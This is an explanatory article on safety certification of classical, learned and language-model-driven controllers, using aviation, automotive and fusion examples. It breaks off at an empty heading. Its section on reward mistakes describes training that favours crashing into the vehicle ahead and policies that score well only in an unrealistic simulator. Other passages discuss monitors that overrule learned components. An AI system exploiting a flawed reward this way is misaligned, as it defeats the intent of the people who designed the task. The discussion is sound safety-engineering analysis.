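# Safety certification of learned and language-model-based controllers

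## What is decision authority in a controller, and what does certification ask of it?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads sensors and sets actuators, the motors, valves and brakes that act on the physical world. Examples include an autopilot, the cruise control in a car and the unit that holds a chemical reactor at temperature. Where a wrong command could injure people, regulators in aviation and several other industries require certification, the formal acceptance that a system meets the safety rules, before it enters service. Certification procedures developed around controllers whose behaviour engineers had written down line by line.

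Two newer kinds of controller are hard to certify under those procedures. The first is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts the network by trial and error until it scores well on a numerical reward. The second, a language-model-driven controller, uses a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, such as those behind chatbots) to pick targets, modes, plans or actions while the machine is running. How hard either one is to certify depends a good deal on what it is allowed to decide and on whether anything else can stop it.

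### The feedback loop and its layers

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a car or a reactor. A sensor measures the plant, the controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, an actuator carries the command out, and the sensor measures the result. The rule that turns measurements into commands is the control law. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write the plant in the standard form

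dx/dt = f(x, u, w),  y = h(x, w)

where x is the state of the plant (for a car, its position and speed), u the command, w the disturbances from outside and y what the sensors report. In the simplest case the control law is then a function u = π(y). Feedback corrects for things nobody predicted, such as a headwind or a worn brake pad. It also brings a danger of its own, because a loop that reacts too late or too strongly can enlarge an error instead of shrinking it.

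A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 400/12, or about 33 metres, and the stop takes 3.3 seconds. Every tenth of a second between the obstacle appearing and the brakes taking effect adds 2 metres. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving at 15 m/s that brakes equally hard, it will travel almost 19 metres before it stops, so a gap of about 15 metres is enough, again before allowing for delay.

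A real car would split this job into layers that run at different rates. The inner loop adjusts brake pressure and motor torque, perhaps a hundred times a second, to hold a commanded speed or deceleration. Above it, the supervisory layer sets the target speed, the following gap and the mode (cruising, following, emergency stop), and can run more slowly. A planning layer picks the lane and the route over seconds or minutes. Each layer's output is the target for the layer below, so an inner loop that works correctly will still hold a gap of 5 metres at 20 m/s if the supervisory layer sets one.

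### Three questions about authority

Decision authority is what a component may decide while the system runs, and what else, if anything, can overrule it. To establish what a component may decide, one has to ask which variables it may set and whether those choices are made at design time or at run time.

On the variables, Eslami and Yu give a useful list. Beyond the actuator command itself, they name four things that a component might change:

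- the parameters of the control law (in the car, how hard to brake for each metre of lost gap);
- the choice among several control laws (the switch from following to emergency stop);
- the workflow, meaning how the modules connect (whether camera data pass through an object tracker before they reach the brake controller);
- the goal (what gap to keep, or whether a smooth ride matters more than arriving on time).

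They define "agency" as run-time authority over some or all of these, and use it to build a five-level hierarchy, from a fixed control law to goals that the system revises while running. Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. An autopilot that flies for hours without pilot input is autonomous, but it has no agency if its control law never changes.

The timing of a decision affects what an assessor can inspect. If an engineer sets a parameter before deployment, the assessor can examine its value, but if a component chooses the value during operation, the assessor can examine only the allowed range and the rule for choosing. Even a component with wide run-time authority works within limits set at design time. Eslami and Yu, for example, treat the permitted families of controllers, the library of tools and the governance constraints as settled before deployment.

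Their definition leaves open whether another component can overrule the choice, which may matter most for safety. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two veterans of safety-critical software, argue that when engineers can offer only weak assurance for a component, the architecture generally has to include another component that compensates. Their example is a "guard", or monitor, a simple and well-assured checker that tests the main component's behaviour during operation. Decision authority therefore depends on a component's place in the architecture as well as on its type of algorithm. For example, a language model that proposes a following gap has less authority if a monitor can reject the proposal than a small neural network that controls the brakes directly.

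| Kind of controller | Who or what fixes the control law | When |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Engineers, usually from a model of the plant | Before service |
| Reinforcement learning | A training program, working from a reward that engineers wrote | Before service if the policy is frozen; otherwise training goes on in service |
| Language-model-driven | Engineers or training fix the inner loop; the language model sets its targets, modes or plans, or picks actions itself | Partly before service, partly at run time |

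A policy is a control law produced by training, and a frozen policy is one whose parameters stay fixed in service. By the definition above, a frozen policy has no more agency than a classical controller, however opaque its network. It is hard to certify because nobody has written down its control law in a form a reviewer can read.

### From hazards to numbers

Safety engineering starts from possible harms and works back to the component. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the traditional process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do in it, and carry out a hazard analysis, which looks for circumstances where the environment and the intended behaviour could together lead to harm. They derive safety requirements from the hazards and check that the requirements deal with every hazard found. They then specify how the system will work, gather evidence that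 the implementation satisfies the safety requirements, and write an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument that ties all of this together. Engineers repeat earlier steps when a design choice introduces a new hazard, as when a fire-suppression system removes one hazard but could itself fail.

In aviation, hazard analysis proceeds function by function. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* lists three ways a function can fail: it can stop, work wrongly, or do something nobody intended. For the car's braking function, these would be no braking, too little braking, and an emergency stop when the road ahead is clear. The third is easy to overlook and may be just as deadly if a lorry is close behind.

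Engineers then grade each failure by its worst effects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses five severity classes for large aircraft. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way of meeting the rule, sets a permitted frequency for each class. The last column gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software.

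| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
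| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, has a rather homely origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, at work on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-caused accidents together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

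10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately and rests on round estimates. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 6 × 10⁷ hours. Over those hours, one condition at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average, and a hundred such conditions would together occur six times. The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft built under them, together with the rest of the guidance, have had an acceptable safety record.

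Under the same guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Designers normally meet the target by ensuring that a catastrophe would require two failures at once. If a backup might be broken, without anyone knowing, for a thousandth of the time, the primary system may fail once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If a car's braking controller and its backup both rely on one radar, a blinded radar disables both, so their failure probabilities cannot be multiplied.

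### Assurance levels

These calculations suit parts that wear out, because a manufacturer can record how often a relay or a valve breaks. A programming mistake instead causes a failure every time a particular input triggers it. Rapita Systems, an avionics-software vendor, states in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The FAA adds that exhaustive testing, the traditional remedy, may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can list all their states.

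Regulators therefore require more rigorous development where the possible harm is greater, and the required degree of rigour is called the assurance level. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C (2017)* describes how the software standard maps the five severity classes to design assurance levels from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) bases the level on the worst credible failure condition, so a component does not get a lower level because it is harmless most of the time. The level determines the objectives for planning, reviewing and testing the software. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), the applicant should satisfy every one of these objectives and produce the records to prove it. Level A thus describes how people built and checked the software, and does not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate below one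 in a billion hours.

Process plants and factories use a different scale, the safety integrity level (SIL) of the international standard IEC 61508. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates the standard's requirements into what a safety function must do, such as close a valve when pressure passes a limit, and how likely the function must be to work. The SIL grades that likelihood from 1 to 4. For a function that is rarely called on, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 calls and one in 100, and SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For a function in continuous use, the limits are rates of dangerous failure, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4.

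Cars use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Under ISO 26262, the level depends on the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver or other people could avert the harm. The last factor makes decision authority part of the rating. Unwanted acceleration in a car park can get a lower level if a driver has a foot near the brake pedal, but that reduction doesn't apply to a car without a driver. The three scales are similar, but a level on one does not convert directly into a level on another.

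### Verification, validation and certification

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that those requirements are right for its real use. Suppose engineers prove that the car, travelling at 20 m/s, always starts braking while the obstacle is at least 33.4 metres away, and that this is enough distance to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². The proof is sound verification, but on a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it will still reach the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The controller met its requirement, but the requirement wrongly assumed that the road would always allow braking at 6 m/s².

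Errors of this second kind appear to dominate in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that all failures trace back to requirements validation and the steps that feed into it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic MCAS function pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. Its developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby base their claim on long experience and give no count of accidents. The claim also concerns software written by hand to a detailed specification, so it isn't evidence that verification will work as well for a trained network.

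Certification is the authority's decision to accept the whole body of evidence. In aviation, the authority first settles the certification basis, which is the list of regulations and special conditions that apply. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a plan for satisfying them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings. Nobody can therefore certify a language model for control in general. An applicant could at most seek approval for an aircraft in which a language model does a defined job.

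The evidence an applicant needs depends on how that job is defined. If a component commands the brakes directly and nothing can overrule it, its worst credible failure is a crash, and it is assigned the strictest level. If an independent monitor sits between the component and the brakes, much of the burden of evidence moves to the monitor, because the FAA expects the reliability of a protective system to match the hazard it protects against. The FAA also lets applicants count on the crew to correct a failure if the warning will reach them, they will recognise it, and they can respond in time without exceptional skill, although it considers the probability of crew error impossible to quantify at present.

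Run-time choice adds work to the hazard analysis, which has to cover everything the component might choose. If the component picks from three modes, engineers can examine each mode and each switch between modes. If it chooses a following gap freely, they have to analyse a continuous range, though they can set its limits. If it can also rewrite its own goals, they need some way to bound those goals in advance, or the list of hazards will be open-ended.

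## How are classical feedback controllers certified?

Engineers choose the form, parameters and limits of a classical control law before the controller enters service, so an assessor can ask them to justify each choice. The assessor needs to know that the law keeps the plant under control and that the software carries out that law and does nothing else. For a car following another vehicle, the mathematics of the control law fits on one page.

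### A control law that can be read

Suppose the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed. Let e be the gap error in metres, meaning the actual gap minus the wanted gap, and let ė be its rate of change, which is the relative speed of the two vehicles. The engineers set the car's acceleration to

u = e + 2ė

The car therefore speeds up when the gap is too wide or widening, and brakes when it is too short or shrinking. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the gains. Because the car's own acceleration closes the gap, the error accelerates at ë = −u, and the loop obeys

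ë + 2ė + e = 0

If the car starts 2 metres too far back at a matching speed, the error after t seconds is e = 2(1 + t)·exp(−t) metres. After five seconds the error is 8 centimetres, and the car never overshoots.

Few real control loops have such a tidy solution. Engineers can still prove stability with a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is a quantity, rather like energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the system runs. Here V = ½(e² + ė²) will do. Its rate of change is

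dV/dt = eė + ėë = eė + ė(−2ė − e) = −2ė²

This is never positive, so V cannot grow. It is zero whenever ė = 0, but V cannot stay constant while the gap is wrong. When ė = 0, the loop equation gives ë = −e, so unless the error is already zero, the relative speed changes at once and V starts to fall again. The error therefore shrinks to zero from any starting point.

The proof also bounds the error, since e² + ė² never exceeds its starting value. If the car reaches the wanted gap while still closing at 3 m/s, the gap can never become more than 3 metres too short. (In the exact solution, it becomes at most 1.1 metres too short.) When the car reaches the wanted gap, the control law requires 6 m/s² of braking, which is the most the car in the earlier example could produce. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it would require 10 m/s². The brakes could not supply that, so the car would no longer follow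 the equation and the proof would no longer apply.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

The equation also assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that the car accelerates exactly as told. Stability margins measure how far reality can depart from such assumptions before the loop becomes unstable. To find them, engineers imagine cutting the loop open, feeding in a wave of frequency ω and examining what comes back. For the car, the response is

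L(s) = (2s + 1)/s², with s = jω

where j is the square root of −1. The numerator is the control law, and the division by s² reflects the two steps from acceleration to speed and from speed to distance.

Feedback normally opposes an error. If a wave comes back at full size but half a cycle (180°) late, the correction reinforces the error and the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that would bring the loop to this point. The wave comes back at full size when

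√(1 + 4ω²)/ω² = 1, so ω² = 2 + √5 and ω ≈ 2.06 radians per second

At that frequency the lag is 180° − arctan(2ω), or about 104°, which leaves a phase margin of about 76°.

A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians. Since 76° is 1.33 radians, the delay margin is 1.33/2.06, or about 0.65 seconds. With a longer delay, the car would speed up and brake in growing swings, each lasting about three seconds. Radar processing, computation and the build-up of brake pressure must together fit within the 0.65 seconds, along with the running time of any language model placed inside the loop.

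The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's overall gain can change before it becomes unstable. The idealised car has no such limit, because any positive multiple of the control law keeps it stable. But with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the phase margin falls to 41° and the gain can rise only by a factor of about 2.4, which engineers would usually quote as 7.7 dB. Flight-control designers commonly look for a gain margin of at least 6 dB and a phase margin of at least 45°, so they would probably want lower gains or faster brakes.

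### From control law to software

An assessor who accepts the control law still needs evidence that the software implements it. Aviation standards handle this with a chain of documents. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that these standards assume behaviour is explicitly specified, traceable, and verifiable by deterministic testing. Cars come under other rules, but the same example can easily illustrate the method.

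Under DO-178C, a high-level requirement might state that the car shall hold the selected gap. A more detailed one would give the formula u = e + 2ė, the braking limit and how often the computer must repeat the calculation. Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and links each piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers question any code without a parent requirement, because it may do something whose hazards nobody has analysed.

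Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At software level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also drive every decision to both outcomes. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

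Suppose the car brakes if the gap is below a limit and the radar is valid, or if the driver presses the pedal. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Gap below limit | Radar valid | Driver pressing pedal | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

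Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gap, tests 1 and 3 only in the radar, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal, and the outcome changes within each pair. If a programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", test 2 would expose the mistake. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of values, but MC/DC can need as few as eleven tests.

MC/DC reveals little about a neural network because it relies on a programmer's decisions appearing in the code as separate branches. Even for ordinary code, it supports only verification, which checks the code against its specification, so all four tests would still pass if the specified gap limit were too short for the road.

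System-level development is meant to catch that kind of mistake, since a programmer can perfectly implement a requirement to command full braking based on a single radar. The aviation guideline for this work is ARP4754B, published by the engineering society SAE International. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a process that starts at the system level under ARP4754B, passes down to DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, and returns to the system level for verification. At the system level, engineers determine which functions the aircraft needs, which system performs each one and what happens if it fails. They assign assurance levels on that basis and validate the requirements. They therefore settle decision authority mainly at this stage.

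### The adaptive controller of the X-15

The scheme is harder to apply when one fixed control law cannot cover the plant's full range of behaviour. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968, at speeds up to Mach 6.7 and heights above 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of the climb. The usual remedy is a gain schedule, a table of gains for different flight conditions, which an assessor can read line by line. The third X-15 instead had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in flight.

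Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain the mechanism in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. High gains gave good performance, so the designers wanted them as high as stability allowed. The controller filtered its output for oscillations at frequencies where instability was likely to appear, around 0.5 Hz in the paper's reconstruction. It lowered the gain when the oscillations exceeded a fixed threshold and raised it otherwise. In effect, this kept the gain near the stability limit, with little gain margin left. Pilots rated the aircraft as highly as the other two X-15s or higher, especially during re-entry. Engineers had fixed the rule for choosing the gains, but nobody could tell in advance which gains would be active at a given moment.

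On 15 November 1967 an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) describes the sequence. Starting one minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted in yaw and then entered a spin, at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5 according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014). It came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later its adaptive controller, the MH-96, went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces to the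 ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26° per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

The adaptive controller's share of the blame is disputed. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced most of the reported events, including the heading drift, the dive and the limit cycle. They conclude that the MH-96 could not adjust its gains well enough to recover, and claim that a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof would have completed every X-15 flight safely. However, they used the 80% loss as a stand-in for the electrical fault, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It therefore seems to be weak support for a claim about some 200 flights.

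Barshi and colleagues identify a wider set of causes. Management had not required environmental testing of the experiment because it did not count as flight-critical equipment. The pilot's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he appears to have mistaken one for the other. Ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape despite clear signs of malfunction. Even so, Barshi and colleagues attribute the final destruction to structural loads from the limit cycle, which engineers already knew could occur near maximum gain. Switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it, and the evidence indicates that Adams forgot to do so when he took direct control. Their account is more convincing as a history of the accident, but it still includes the controller among the causes.

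NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system for the agency's Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

### Neural-network adaptation on the F-15

Four decades after the accident, NASA tested whether a small neural network could help a damaged aircraft stay controllable. The network added corrections to the conventional controller of a heavily modified F-15. When the aircraft's response differed from a reference model of good handling, a learning rule adjusted the network's weights 80 times a second. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, report a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded, which is weaker than showing that they settle.

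In one series of flights, NASA simulated damage by changing how the small forward wings (canards) responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the margins for the pitch loop, which controls nose-up and nose-down motion. In the table, a more negative canard multiplier means a worse failure. The last two columns convert his gain margins from decibels into the loss of loop gain the aircraft could tolerate.

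| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation | Tolerable loss of gain, no adaptation | Tolerable loss of gain, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | Not flown | 7% | Not flown |

Adaptation made much more difference in the severe failures than in the mildest one. It increased delay tolerance proportionally less than phase margin, because it also made the loop faster. At −1.50, dividing each phase margin by its frequency, as in the car example, gives a delay margin of about 0.15 seconds without adaptation and 0.21 seconds with it.

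A stability margin is defined for a fixed control law, but this controller's weights kept changing, so Bosworth calculated these margins with the weights held at their average values. He calls that choice somewhat arbitrary, although comparisons with weights from other moments suggested it was reasonable. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.50, the weights moved again and one reached its limit. The loop gain continued to rise, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule did not measure stability margin, so it would react only after oscillations had started.

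Another series simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports how two pilots rated the handling in formation flight on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Without a failure, the ratings were 2 and 3. With the jam and no adaptation, the first ratings were 6 and 5, but later ratings were mostly 3 or 4 as the pilots learned to compensate. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but with it one pilot rated the sideways handling 7 in two of his three tests. His corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other, causing a rolling oscillation that the other pilot did not experience.

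The two pilots were flying the same software, but their inputs had trained it differently, and the weights at the end of each flight gave the aircraft different roll responses. An assessor could not have learned from reading the code how the aircraft would handle after ten minutes with a particular pilot. The designers had also set the learning rule to ignore small errors so that it would not adapt constantly. The roll errors during the oscillation fell below that threshold, so a weight that could have corrected the problem hardly changed. A smaller threshold might have helped, but it would also have made the system more sensitive.

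NASA cleared the experiment for flight by restricting the network's authority, since nobody had fully predicted how the network would behave. Larson and colleagues describe limits and monitors in the flight computers that could disconnect the network and return the aircraft to its conventional control laws. The first version reacted too slowly. In a simulation where the network suddenly commanded full nose-up, the monitor disconnected it at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The engineers then added a limiter on how far the command could move in one direction over a short time, which held the peak to about 2.3 g.

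### MCAS and the authority of one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is the opposite case, in which a simple, fully deterministic function with no learned components had too much authority. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the angle of attack was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

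MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6° of tail movement, then raised the limit to 2.5° per activation so that it would also work at low speed. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still read high, MCAS would activate again about five seconds later, so a stuck sensor could move the tail far more than 2.5° in total. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. That crash and the loss of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people.

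The software did what its requirements specified, and complete MC/DC testing would only have confirmed that it responded to its sensor as specified. The mistake was in the system-level assessment, where Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore did not prohibit relying on one sensor. Boeing assumed in this classification that pilots would promptly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included a false angle-of-attack reading. In the accidents, such a reading also set off a stall warning and contradictory speed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to diagnose several problems at once.

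Anyone with access to the requirements could have read how MCAS worked, but it was still unsafe because a single sensor could trigger repeated tail movements. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once for each high-angle event, and limit the tail movement so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

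## What changes when the control law is learned?

The designers of MCAS wrote its control law themselves. In reinforcement learning, engineers write only a formula that scores behaviour, and a training program searches for a control law that scores highly.

### From a score to a control law

For the car that follows another vehicle, training repeats five steps:

1. A simulator, which is a program that imitates the plant, supplies the state: the gap error e and its rate of change ė.
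2. The policy computes an action from the state, here the acceleration u.
3. The simulator moves both vehicles forward by, say, a tenth of a second.
4. The engineers' formula turns the new state and the action into a number, the reward.
5. After many such steps, the training program adjusts the policy's parameters and starts again.

Suppose the untrained policy brakes at 1 m/s² when the car is a metre too close and closing at 1 m/s. In one run, the program tries 1.5 m/s² instead, and the total reward is higher than usual. It then changes the parameters so that the policy brakes harder in that state and in similar ones. The program compares total rewards because braking now may raise the reward only seconds later. It usually gives later rewards less weight by applying a discount factor slightly below 1.

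Let the reward per second be −(e² + 2ė² + wu²), where w is the price of accelerating or braking hard. For a plant as simple as this one, control theory gives the best possible law exactly, provided later rewards count in full:

u = e/√w + ė·√(2/w + 2/√w)

At w = 1 this is u = e + 2ė, the law that engineers chose by hand in the earlier example. A successful training run would end close to it without anyone writing it down. Other values of w give other laws, and the table shows what each law does when the car reaches the desired gap while still closing at 3 m/s.

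| Price w | Best control law | Initial braking | Gap becomes too short by | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | u = 0.1e + 0.47ė | 1.4 m/s² | 4.2 m | 2.3 s |
| 1 | u = e + 2ė | 6 m/s² | 1.1 m | 0.65 s |
| 0.01 | u = 10e + 14.8ė | 44 m/s² | 0.2 m | 0.10 s |

Each law is the best one for its reward. With the first, a car that should keep a 4-metre gap in slow traffic would hit the vehicle ahead. The third needs seven times the braking that the car can produce, and it becomes unstable if the brakes respond a tenth of a second late. It scores well only in a simulator with instant, unlimited brakes. Engineers still make safety decisions, but they make them when they set w, model the brakes and choose which situations to simulate. With a neural network and a realistic simulator, they also have no formula for the best law to compare with the learned one.

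### A learned controller for a fusion experiment

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic coils to hold a hot plasma for fusion research. Its operators normally use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and redesigning them for a new shape takes a lot of work. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network that replaced these controllers on a Swiss research tokamak. The network took in magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

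The reward combined scores for how closely the plasma matched each target. If a simulated run broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, it ended at once with a large negative reward. For each run, the training program also drew new values for quantities the engineers could not know exactly, including the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance. It hid these values from the policy, so only a policy that worked across the whole range could score well. Training took one to three days in most cases, with 5,000 simulators running in parallel.

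On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the learned policy at a preset time. In the basic test, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape, against targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Other policies trained with the same method held a strongly elongated plasma, which is highly unstable vertically, and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

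The policy controlled the coil voltages directly. In training, simulated runs ended when they reached the current limit, which favoured policies that stay below it and so reduces the chance of a violation. A limiter between the network and the coils would have blocked any excessive command.

### Frozen policies and policies that go on learning

Degrave and colleagues froze the trained policy's weights and removed the random variation used during training to try out new actions, so the same inputs always produced the same voltages. An assessor can therefore repeat a test on such a policy and get the same result. Researchers can also try to prove properties of it, as the next section describes.

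The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that are frozen before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. The designer can establish a frozen system's safety before it enters service, but has to do so again for every retrained version. Nobody can assess every version of a system that keeps learning, so the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. NASA's F-15 flights had already shown this difficulty on a small scale, when two pilots' inputs trained the same software to handle differently.

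Reinforcement learning makes certification harder because it has to experiment. A training program can test whether braking later earns a higher reward only by braking later, which is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous on a motorway. The program also needs a reliable reward signal in service. If a dirty radar wrongly reports a perfect gap to the car ahead, the program will reinforce whatever the car was doing.

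NASA has also flown a system that modelled the aircraft and adapted its controller in flight, without using reinforcement learning. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes its tests, in which the pilot of a small uncrewed aircraft had no control while the adaptive system was flying. He could switch at any time to a mode in which his stick moved the control surfaces directly, so he did not depend on what the system had learned.

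### What traceability and coverage no longer establish

Freezing the weights does not restore the chain of documents that DO-178C relies on. The FAA points out that training breaks the link between broad and detailed requirements, because the trained network takes the place of the detailed requirements. None of the tokamak policy's 266,280 parameters individually represents the requirement to "stay below the current limit", and changing any one of them would typically alter the voltages slightly in many situations.

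Engineers can still check the lower half of the chain, which is that the compiled code computes the network correctly and on time. Degrave and colleagues, for example, tested every compiled policy to make sure it met its 50-microsecond deadline. These checks don't establish whether the network is a good controller.

Structural coverage becomes easy to achieve and nearly worthless. A network's code has few branches, so a single test can execute almost every statement. In the tokamak policy, 768 units apply one formula to positive inputs and another to negative ones. A few tests might make every unit use both formulas, but there are 2⁷⁶⁸ (about 10²³¹) combinations of positive and negative inputs across the units. Many of these may be unreachable, but no one could test even a tiny fraction of the rest.

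A learned control law also affects hazard analysis, because the abnormal behaviour of a trained network may not be identifiable in advance, according to the FAA. In its roadmap, the FAA concludes that existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems and suggests stress testing the component extensively, then testing it further in the system and the whole aircraft.

### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

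A training program optimises the reward as written, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the car loses points for every second in which the gap to the vehicle ahead is wrong, and a collision ends the run with a penalty of 20 points. In stop-and-go traffic the gap is never exactly right, so even a good driver might lose half a point per second, or 30 points over a minute. Driving into the vehicle ahead after two seconds would lose only 21. Training would therefore favour the crash, even though the designers intended the penalty to prevent it.

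A penalty of 1,000 removes this problem. Training then also favors adding up to one point of gap error to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. This trade-off between comfort and safety is a decision about acceptable risk, and an assessor would have to look for it in a training script. Tests that use the same score may not reveal a bad choice of penalty.

Training sometimes finds a useful solution that nobody requested. When the tokamak team asked only for a steady plasma position and current, training produced a policy that made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. Training could have produced the same policy for an experiment that needed an elongated plasma if its designers had forgotten to include the shape in the reward.

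A reward can also leave out something that matters to the task. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a policy called Swift to race a drone through seven gates. They rewarded it for making progress towards the next gate and keeping it in the camera's view. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions (5 of 9, 4 of 7 and 6 of 9) and set the fastest time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

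Swift's reward for speed was adequate for time trials, but a race also depends on the opponent, which neither the reward nor the policy's inputs included. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, which may explain some of the eight collisions.

### The gap between simulator and plant

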